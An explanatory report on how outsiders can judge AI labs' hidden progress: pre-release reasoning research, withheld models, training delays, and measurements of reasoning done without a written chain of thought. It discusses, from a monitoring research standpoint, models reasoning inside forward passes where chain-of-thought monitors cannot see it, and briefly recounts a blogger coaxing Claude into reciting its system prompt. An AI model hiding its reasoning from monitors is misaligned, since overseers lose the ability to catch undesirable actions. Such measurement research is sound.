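OpenAI saved computing power whenever GPT-5's router chose the fast model, and some commentators concluded that this was the real purpose of the design. OpenAI's stated aim of a simpler menu would have led to the same router. Knowing how often the router chose the fast model when the slower one would have given a better answer could help to separate the two explanations, but only OpenAI has the necessary data on individual requests.

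## Reasoning research before a reasoning product is released

Model names and effort settings describe what a company has decided to sell. By the time the company releases a model, its researchers may have worked on the method for months, and its staff may already be using the model. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about five months after OpenAI launched o1. During those months, an outsider could easily have concluded that Anthropic had not yet tried reasoning training.

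Early on, the lack of a product is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a lab is or isn't doing this research. A lab that isn't will have no reasoning product. If a lab that is will still have none 80% of the time, because products take months to build, the probability that the research is under way becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

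The observer should therefore lower their estimate only from 50% to 44%. After a few years without a product, the 80% might fall to 10%, and the same calculation would give 9%.

Some people suspected instead that Anthropic had been working on reasoning before it released a reasoning product. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI research, noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had a system prompt that mentioned "antThinking" tags. The commenter also noted that Anthropic's chief executive had since written about the company's success with reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The commenter drew no explicit conclusion but hinted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received reasoning training before o1 came out.

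### What the antThinking tags were for

The tags belonged to the instructions for artifacts, which are documents, programs and other work that the Claude app displays separately from the chat. In *Claude can't tell you what it's thinking*, the blogger njpearman describes coaxing Claude 3.5 Sonnet into reciting these instructions. Immediately before creating an artifact, the instructions required the model to "think for one sentence" between the tags about whether the content was suitable for one. If it was, the model had to decide in another sentence whether to create a new artifact or update an old one.

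This was a decision about how to present an answer. Two sentences might take 50 tokens, while OpenAI's reasoning models write hundreds or tens of thousands. The same prompt used an "antArtifact" tag to mark the artifact, so the tags were probably there to help the app separate the parts of a response. An ordinary instruct model could follow such an instruction without reasoning training.

The app did hide the sentence from users. njpearman found no antThinking tags in the data that reached the browser, and guessed that software on the server was removing them. When Claude tried to recite the instruction, its reply froze where the tag should have appeared and ended in a network error. njpearman first suspected that Anthropic was protecting the prompt, but Claude gave the sentence when asked to write it backwards, which suggested that the software had treated a quoted tag as a real one.

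njpearman did not test whether the model would write the tags through the API, without the app's instructions. Even that would have shown only that training had taught it the format.

### What Amodei said about Anthropic's training

Remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are better evidence, though they are not about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, he published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* to argue for US restrictions on chip sales to China. He wrote that reinforcement learning on chains of thought had become a new focus in 2024, and that Anthropic was among the companies that had found it "greatly increases performance" on tasks such as mathematics and programming contests.

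Amodei had a reason to mention this, because R1 was attracting enormous attention and Anthropic had no reasoning model on sale. Less than a month later, the company announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) describes as its first model "explicitly trained to use more inference time tokens", that is, to write more while answering. Anthropic must have been well advanced with this work when Amodei wrote the essay, so the models it sold that January were not a reliable guide to its research.

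Such research was also cheap enough to go unnoticed. Amodei said that every company was still spending little on this stage of training, and that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. By comparison, he said, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Amodei did not say that Anthropic had used the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that the model was trained nine to twelve months before the essay, or roughly between January and April 2024. He also wrote that models from before the shift to reasoning typically had only a "tiny amount" of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably one of them, but we can't be certain from his account because he dated the shift only to 2024.

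Anthropic may still have given Claude 3.5 Sonnet some training on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeekMath had described that method by February 2024, and a chat model can also learn to reason in steps from ordinary worked solutions. But neither the tags nor the essay shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the kind of training that taught o1 to use a long chain of thought. If results from Anthropic's 2024 experiments reached a chat model before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 is a more likely candidate because it came later. The essay contains no evidence of that either.

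Product design may explain part of the five-month gap after o1. Interconnects suggested, as an outside guess, that a model with both thinking and non-thinking modes might take longer to develop than one built only for reasoning. If so, a lab could start its research at the same time as a rival and still release a product later.

### The rumour of a larger model

Another theory about Claude 3.5 Sonnet was that Anthropic had used a larger, unreleased model to improve it. In December 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it performed well. They said the company had held it back and used it to generate training data for Sonnet and help score Sonnet's outputs during reinforcement learning.

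They gave cost as the reason. Sonnet had improved a great deal but was still about as cheap to run, so releasing Opus as well made little economic sense. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* found this account illuminating and noted that larger models cost more to run.

Amodei denied that any bigger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial of the Opus rumour. But Patel and colleagues were writing about the "new" Sonnet of October 2024, and the training dates in Amodei's next sentence fit only the original from June. He may have meant both versions, but if he meant only the original, his statement and the rumour could both be true.

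Even if Opus helped train Sonnet, that would not show that either model had reasoning training. A larger model can write good examples for a smaller one just because it is more capable.

Reports also disagreed about why Opus 3.5 never appeared. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites anonymous sources inside Anthropic who said the model had not performed as well as expected for its size and cost. According to a Bloomberg News report quoted by Willison, Anthropic had removed Opus 3.5 from its website, which a spokesperson called a marketing decision to show only models that were available and benchmarked. Amodei said he still planned to release it but would not commit to a date.

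These accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a model can do well on tests and still not be worth its price. Without naming Opus, Amodei said in his January essay that companies sometimes train larger models that are "not yet ready" or that need more than one attempt. Nobody outside Anthropic could test the model to find out which explanation was right.

### Amodei's description of DeepSeek-V3

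Amodei's essay also shows how hard it is for an expert to describe another company's training. He called DeepSeek-V3 "a pure pretrained model", but added in a footnote that it had the small amount of reinforcement learning that was typical before the shift to reasoning. He wrote that DeepSeek built V3, then added a second stage of training to make R1.

DeepSeek had already reported in its V3 paper that the model's fine-tuning data came partly from an internal version of R1, so it had a working reasoning model before it finished its chat model. But it released V3 first, in December 2024, and R1 in January 2025. From those dates alone, a reader would naturally assume, as Amodei's description implies, that V3 came before any of the work on R1.

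Amodei warned that outsiders could not determine everything about the two models and said he was giving his best understanding. He also said he would take DeepSeek at its word about how it had trained them, so he was not disputing the report. He may have left out the distillation to keep a short explanation simple. The omission made little difference to his main argument, which was about the cost of training and the supply of chips.

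The omission matters more to anyone comparing V3's scores with R1's to see what reasoning training adds, because the distillation had probably already narrowed the gap.

### Claude Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model in early April and gave access to about 50 partners, who could use it only for defensive cybersecurity. For around six weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had a model much more capable than any it sold, and the public could not have learned this from its list of products.

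The system card attributes the restriction to the model's hacking ability. In tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Willison quotes the company as saying it did not plan to release this model generally, but hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards. He found the security risks credible and the delay reasonable. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the programme.

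In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi called Anthropic's model the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a company had initially withheld from the public altogether. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of a general worry about what easily produced machine-written text might do, and thezvi notes that the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic withheld its model because it had found a specific danger in its own tests.

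A lab may restrict a release even when its safety rules don't require it to. Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. An outsider who knew the policy therefore could not have used it to predict the restriction, and would have been wrong to conclude that the model had crossed one of the policy's limits.

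Insiders can also misjudge a model. Anthropic says in the system card that it discovered oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate what its models could do. It also says that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgement, because Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the more objective tests.

By November, other unreleased models had gone further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only. Besides these anonymous accounts, there was a mathematical result. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem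 that had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders could learn more about Anthropic's progress from that proof than from its list of products.

### Delays at four stages

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposes AI legislation and describes several steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Four of those steps involve waiting, each at a different stage of a model's development.

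| Stage | What Anthropic decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | To start training its next model in January instead of November | At least six weeks |
| Internal use | To limit staff use of one frontier model while testing continued | Not stated |
| Research | To wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment |
| General release | To pause releases of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |

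Some news coverage confused these stages. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the six weeks to a model's public release and its use by employees, although it also quotes Amodei's separate remarks on both. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) correctly reported that the company had postponed training, but its headline referred to a release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) correctly referred to training in their titles.

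A delayed release suggests that a finished model exists and that staff may already be using it, whereas a delay in pretraining means that the model doesn't exist yet. Anthropic had both kinds of delay at once, with different models.

A delay at one stage also doesn't stop work at the others. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research would continue. He thinks this modeled estimate is slightly too low. In the same model, a 14-day wait before using a new model for research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. The comparison depends on many uncertain assumptions, but it is consistent with labs relying heavily on their newest models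 to build the next ones, in which case a lab can benefit from a model it never sells.

### Safety and competition

Amodei said the pretraining delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (its parameters). In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that delays a model gives up part of its lead.

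Competition can also give a company a reason to hold back its best model. Doing so protects the model from distillation by rivals, and the company can still use it in its own research. There is no direct evidence that this motive caused the delays of 2026.

A safety delay may also bring commercial benefits. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after they had begun trading. The company was also facing criticism from safety researchers, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. The rise may have had other causes, and it doesn't show that Amodei's reasons were insincere. But outsiders can't assume that a delay was costly and treat the cost as proof that the motive was safety.

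One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to their next stage of training as usual. From outside, the two would look the same. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim after such a public statement. Some people outside the company may also be able to check, since Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

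## Reasoning that is never written down

Unwritten reasoning is problem-solving that a model does inside its forward passes, with no intermediate steps in the output, so an evaluator who reads everything the model writes will still miss it. Several groups measured it in 2026 and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, could solve without writing any steps many competition mathematics problems that take a good student tens of minutes.

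### Several steps in one pass

In a forward pass, each layer can use what the layers below it have computed, both for the current token and for earlier ones. If someone asks for the capital of the country with a maple leaf on its flag, lower layers can connect the flag with Canada, and higher layers can use that result to find Ottawa. The model then writes "Ottawa" without having written "Canada". Researchers call this kind of question two-hop, because answering it takes two lookups, and the second depends on the first.

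The number of layers limits how many such steps can follow one another. If each step takes two layers, a network with 80 layers can do at most 40 dependent steps in a pass, although it can do many independent steps in parallel. Some problems can be solved either way. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions in a row, but adding them in pairs takes only three rounds, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third.

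Other problems are harder to rearrange. One example is starting with 13, squaring it, keeping the last two digits and repeating, which gives 69, 61, 21 and 41. Without a shortcut, each result can be calculated only after the one before it, so a long enough chain will need more steps than the model's layers can perform.

A longer prompt doesn't remove the limit in a standard transformer, because results move only upwards through the layers until the model writes a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) uses "depth" to mean how far a model can get in a single step.

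Developers can increase a model's depth by adding layers. They can also run the same layers more than once before each token, a design called a looped transformer. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*).

Astra is certainly better at multi-hop questions than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, lists examples that Sol answered badly without a chain of thought. Astra was good at some of them, fair at others and bad at the rest. The examples were chosen because they were instructive, so they illustrate the difference between the models but don't measure it.

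### A time horizon without written steps

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure unwritten reasoning. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use and AI safety. Prompts written for each benchmark and restrictions on output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. The main estimate uses mostly short answers, which leave little room for reasoning within the answer.

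To compare such different tasks, the researchers estimated how long each question would take a person with a calculator, paper and pencil. They used recorded times for some benchmarks, small trials for others, and estimates from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the rest.

They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve describes how the success rate falls as questions get longer, and it can be written as

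success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where t is the human working time and s controls how steeply the curve falls. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon, the length of question at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that h is 3 minutes and s is 1. The model should then solve 75% of one-minute questions, 50% of three-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute questions. The minutes describe the difficulty of the question for a person, and the model itself may answer in a second or two.

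Because human times are uncertain, Ward and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't rely on them. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and they took the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | Time to double | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
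| Human working time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days |
| o3-mini's reasoning tokens | About 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341–571 days |

The second result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 does the equivalent of 1,500 tokens of unwritten reasoning, because it may use a shorter method than o3-mini or have memorized the answer. The narrower interval for tokens is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers included the uncertainty in human times but treated the token counts as exact.

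The horizon for models that can write out their reasoning has grown faster. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days with the 182 days that Kwa and colleagues at METR found on software tasks. Over two years, the horizon grows about fourfold at the slower rate and about 16-fold at the faster one. The two trends separate after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues say this is because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

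That explanation fits the rise of reasoning training, but the comparison is loose because METR's tasks were long software projects, while most of the questions here had short answers. The interval of 167 to 691 days also includes 182, so the data don't rule out equal growth.

The estimate changed little when the researchers removed any single model, added tasks with longer answers, or kept only the questions with measured human times. Across subject areas, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

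### What the three minutes leave out

Some of the questions test factual recall, so part of the horizon reflects memory. Ward and colleagues think their headline figure still tracks reasoning well, though imperfectly, because many of the other questions depend heavily on reasoning.

Forcing a short answer may also make a model look weaker than it is. A model trained to write thousands of tokens before answering has had little practice answering immediately, and a better prompt or different questions might raise its score. The researchers therefore describe their figure as a lower bound. However, remembered answers can make a model seem better at reasoning than it is, so the figure is a safer lower bound on its ability to answer without written steps than on its ability to reason.

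The experiment prohibited written steps, so it measures what models could do without writing out their reasoning, not what they do in ordinary use. Ward and colleagues don't claim that current models hide their reasoning, and they note that some models write out steps even when they don't need to.

They judge that the equivalent of three minutes of human thought might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for complex long-term planning. This is their opinion, and the equivalence is rough, because a model that can answer a question that takes a person three minutes hasn't necessarily done the thinking a person would do in that time.

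If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. That forecast was checked against a new model within months.

### GPT-6 Astra outgrows the test

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports results for Astra on 37 of the same benchmarks. The model did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, and its accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The gains were very uneven, as these results without a chain of thought show:

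| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% | Too long to measure |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% | Too long to measure |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles on a grid) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

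Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake but failed most of the KenKen puzzles. KenKen may be harder because a solver has to try and abandon more possibilities, which is difficult in a fixed number of layers, but the experiment didn't test this.

An overall horizon was difficult to calculate because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the suite has too few long tasks to show where the model starts to fail. The ordinary method gave a horizon of 2.5 hours for the short-answer benchmarks, with a very flat curve (s = 0.276). These values imply that Astra would solve about 35% of tasks that take a person 24 hours, without writing down any steps. The researchers did not trust the fit and tried other methods.

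| Method | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Ten invented benchmarks of 2–96 hours added, with a score of 0% on each | 19 minutes |
| Benchmarks on which accuracy barely varied removed | 9 minutes |

The researchers settled on a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, and thought 15 to 40 minutes most likely. This range depends heavily on the invented benchmarks. The researchers defended these by arguing that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail longer versions. A commenter objected that the data give no reason to think Astra would score zero on every task longer than two hours, and that it might complete half of the tasks that take between two and four hours. The commenter would say only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes.

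The objection is good, and accuracy on individual benchmarks is better evidence than any overall horizon. Those accuracy figures still show a large jump. At one doubling every 373 days, an increase from 3 minutes to 19 should take about 2.7 years, but both models came out in 2026. The size of the jump is uncertain, because the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to just over an hour.

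### Counting as an aid to calculation

Another experiment in the Astra follow-up helps separate reasoning from memory. The researchers added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question as filler. These numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the network more tokens to process before the answer. The extra tokens provided room for more parallel calculations but no additional layers.

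With 500 of these numbers, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose 12.4 points from 77.1%. Counting to 500 should have made little difference if the model had only been remembering answers, so at least some of its success must have come from calculation. The gain was 3.7 points on GPQA's science questions, where knowledge matters more.

Filler did not help on every test. Ten filler numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points on a test of strategic reasoning. The experiment covered only some of the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much of Astra's overall result comes from memory.

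### The UK institute's measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before their release, found a similar jump. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A system is monitorable to the extent that a person or another model can catch it doing something undesirable, and written reasoning is one of the things a monitor can check. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected.

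AISI used mathematics problems to test how much models can do without writing out their working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested solved problems estimated to take at most 6 minutes.

The 40 minutes fall within the interval of 17 to 41 minutes that the follow-up study gives for Astra on competition mathematics. The two groups may have used different problems and timed them differently, so the match could be partly luck. But both found that Astra was far ahead of earlier models, and AISI's result doesn't depend on invented benchmarks. That result applies only to mathematics, one of Astra's strong subjects, and would be a poor guide to how well the model does on a KenKen puzzle.

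### The link to pretraining

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues examined how pretraining, network design, reinforcement learning and model-written training data affect this ability. They found that unwritten reasoning improved with some changes to network design and with lower perplexity in the base model.

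Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Pretraining directly optimizes the model to lower this number.

When a document gives a problem and its answer without the working, a model can predict the answer only by remembering it or by calculating it inside its forward passes. As a model gets better at predicting such text, it may therefore also get better at unwritten reasoning. This may happen long before any reasoning training.

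draganover compiled further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought, and called on all frontier labs to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI had done. A correlation of this kind doesn't prove that perplexity is the cause. Newer models often have more parameters, better data and a different design as well, and any of these could improve both measures.

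Reinforcement learning had a different effect in the OpenAI study, where both it and model-written training data could make models better at controlling what they write in a chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

The subject was already controversial. A press report had made Astra's design public in early September, and Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who also worked on the time-horizon study, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well their models can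 be monitored. Pachocki also co-wrote the November study, which does part of what that paper asked for.

### Labels and empty traces

A "non-reasoning" label gives little information about unwritten reasoning, which the OpenAI study links to pretraining and network design. A chat model and a reasoning model may share a base model, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 did, and turning off thinking in a hybrid model does not change its layers. An instruct model built on a strong new base model may well do more unwritten reasoning in its forward passes than an older reasoning model.

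A "reasoning" label doesn't guarantee a written trace, either. Willison, who tried GPT-6 Astra at five effort levels, noted that it did not accept the setting "none", so customers can't switch its reasoning off. The Astra follow-up instead used low effort and a system prompt meant to make the model answer from memory. In the filler experiment, all 71,000 or so responses contained zero reasoning tokens, and the model still solved most of the competition problems.

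A bill can list zero reasoning tokens even when the model reasoned, just as a trace can be empty. The steps may be in the answer, as they often are with hybrid models. If the answer is only a number, the model may have calculated it, remembered it or guessed it.

Which of these is most likely depends on the model and the task. When Astra correctly answers a new competition problem that would take a person ten minutes, an empty trace is no reason to doubt that it worked out the answer. It would be much more surprising if Astra solved a ten-minute KenKen puzzle with an empty trace, and worth checking whether it had written its steps in the answer or seen the puzzle in training.

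## What outsiders can measure, and where labels mislead comparisons

Outsiders can't see inside a commercial model, but they can measure how much it writes, how many tokens the company bills, how long a response takes and what it costs. They can also cut responses short and see how accuracy changes. These measurements all concern written reasoning, so they miss whatever a model works out inside its forward passes. Each has other weaknesses too, so an observer learns most by comparing several.

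### The length of the visible answer

Visible length is easy to measure and most informative when a model has no hidden trace. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems. When the prompt did not ask for an explanation, 58.3% of responses still contained one. Asking for one raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, so the additional text probably contributed to the gain.

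Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same problems with thinking on and off. Thinking made the output 11 to 33 times as long and raised accuracy by 2.8 to 22.1 points. Problems that produced long responses with thinking on also tended to produce long ones with it off. This may be because the model writes out more steps for harder problems in both modes, although some problems also need longer solutions, such as bigger programs.

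Long output isn't always reasoning. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself on 9–12% of mathematics problems until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. In *GardenBench* (2026), a set of short daily tests, Command A+ wrote more than 10,000 tokens on average and scored only 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models, wrote about as much as the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, which used fewer than 1,000 tokens.

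Average output length also depends heavily on the questions. Milios and Pal found that, on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, outputs for the problem at the 90th percentile of length were 11 to 121 times as long as those for the problem at the 10th, depending on the model. Length can also depend on which company hosts the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's output length varied significantly between hosts, so the researchers used only one host for that model.

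### Tokens on the bill

If a company hides the trace but charges for it, customers can roughly estimate its length from the bill. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompt settings. The visible answers averaged 1,000 to 1,300 tokens, and the hidden reasoning 1,700 to 3,500. Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of what the model wrote. The API's summaries of the reasoning were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three settings.

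*Token Budgets* (2026) says that the hidden volume can reach 5 to 50 times the visible volume. It also says that if a user cancels a response while it is still arriving, the user's software may never receive the final usage report and will then record too few tokens.

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared the number of characters that customers received, including any visible trace, with the number of tokens on the bill. A token usually corresponds to about three characters, so a much lower ratio suggests that the company withheld or condensed some of the text. These were the ratios in mid-2025:

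| Models | Characters received per billed token | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 3–3.4 | The full trace |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | A mostly intact trace |
| Gemini models | About 1 | A condensed trace |
| OpenAI and other Claude models | 0.3 | A short summary |

Some APIs report reasoning tokens separately, but Nous Research found many of these figures unreliable. Anthropic's count covered only the shortened version of the trace, and some other models' reported reasoning was longer than the entire response, which is impossible. When a figure failed such checks and the trace was hidden, the researchers estimated it from the total:

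hidden tokens = billed output tokens − (characters in the answer / 3.1)

In an invented example, a company bills 2,000 output tokens for an answer of 930 characters. At 3.1 characters per token, the answer accounts for about 300 tokens, so about 1,700 were hidden. Using a ratio of 3 or 3.4 instead would change the result by less than 30 tokens. The ratio can be quite different for program code or languages other than English, so a tester should count the answer's tokens directly where possible.

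The 1,700 hidden tokens may include more than a single chain of thought. Some may be instructions to a search engine or another tool. Others may come from parallel attempts, in which the system tries the same problem several times and returns one answer.

### Delay and speed

Users can roughly check the bill by timing the delay before the answer starts. Suppose the model in the invented example writes 50 tokens per second and needs one second to read the prompt. Its 1,700 hidden tokens should take 1,700 / 50 = 34 seconds to write, so the answer should start after about 35 seconds.

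A measured delay of 33 or 38 seconds would be consistent with the bill. If the answer started after eight seconds, the model would have had to write more than 240 tokens per second. It might have made several attempts at once, or the company might have reported the wrong count. A delay of 90 seconds could mean that the request waited in a queue or that the model was using a tool. Timing alone can't distinguish these explanations.

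The difference between modes can still be obvious. Artificial Analysis reports a median wait of 33.35 seconds for Kimi K2.5's first answer token in reasoning mode and 2.83 seconds in non-reasoning mode.

The same model can run at different speeds because companies process many customers' requests together in batches. Larger batches make better use of the hardware but can slow down each response. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, Artificial Analysis (2025) measured about 8 tokens per second on the standard service and 50 on a faster, more expensive one. At those speeds, 1,700 hidden tokens would take about three and a half minutes on the standard service and 34 seconds on the faster one. A tester should therefore measure speed and delay on the same service at about the same time, ideally using the visible part of the same response to measure speed.

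Some published delays also depend on the model's label. Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2 (high) vs. Kimi K2* explains that the company includes thinking time only for reasoning models. For a non-reasoning model, the measured delay ends at the first token of any kind. The 1.07 seconds reported for Kimi K2 may therefore be the time until the first word of its reasoning, with the answer arriving much later.

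The company's measure of total response time has the same problem because it assumes a 500-token answer. A non-reasoning model that writes 3,000 tokens of working before its conclusion would look as fast as a model that generates tokens at the same speed but finishes in 500.

### Price per token and cost per answer

A model's price per token is a poor predictor of how many tokens it will use. In Milios and Pal's tests on LiveCodeBench, 1,000 calls to gpt-oss-120b cost $0.64 at medium effort and $3.73 at high effort, although the price per token was the same. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 89.5%. Output tokens from DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost less than a third as much as those from gpt-oss-120b, but 1,000 calls to it cost $0.90, more than gpt-oss-120b at medium effort.

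Cost per answer is more useful to a buyer, but it too is a poor measure of reasoning. Artificial Analysis calculated that running all its tests on Kimi K2 Thinking cost $356 on the standard service and $1,172 on the faster one. Both services ran the same model, so the higher price was for speed.

On long tasks, the cost can also depend on how much material the model has to read. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) vs. Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning)* lists 48,000 output tokens per task for Kimi K3, 32,000 reasoning tokens and an average cost of $2.00. At $15 per million, 48,000 output tokens cost $0.72. If those 48,000 tokens include the reasoning, most of the cost must have come from input, such as files and the results of earlier steps.

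Token counts are a poor measure of computation when models differ in size, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. In his post *Kimi K2*, thezvi recommends comparing cost or computation instead for this reason. Token counts are still the right measure of how much a model writes.

### Accuracy under a token limit

A tester can also limit the length of each response and see how accuracy changes. If accuracy falls sharply, the model probably needed the missing text, either for its reasoning or just to reach its final answer. Marie's test of instruct models works this way.

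In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the token limit from 256 to 1,024 improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers, made one worse, and increased average use by only 2.9 tokens. A token limit is therefore a poor measure of how much a model writes.

A token limit that suits one kind of model can make another look incompetent. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, first allowed 128 tokens per response. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 1.8% because the limit cut off its reasoning, and its score recovered when the researchers raised the limit to 1,024. A reader who didn't know how many answers were unfinished could easily have mistaken the first score for a lack of ability.

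Token limits can also make a comparison between modes fairer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared ordinary thinking with NoThinking, a prompt that skips the reasoning trace. Without a limit, thinking was more accurate on a single attempt. When the researchers gave both methods similar numbers of tokens, NoThinking generally did better. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking still led on a single attempt, but NoThinking did better when each method had two or more.

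Part of thinking mode's usual advantage comes from writing more. The limit may also have put thinking at a disadvantage, because a model stopped mid-trace has not yet written up a solution. On LiveCodeBench, skipping the trace saved few tokens, so comparing the two modes there is not a good test of the effect of writing less.

### Auditing hidden token counts

Customers normally have to trust the company's count of hidden tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a dishonest company could inflate it, either by reporting more tokens than the model wrote or by padding the trace with useless text. With padding, the count would be accurate but would exaggerate the amount of reasoning. The paper also warns that services built on agents could inflate the number of hidden calls they make.

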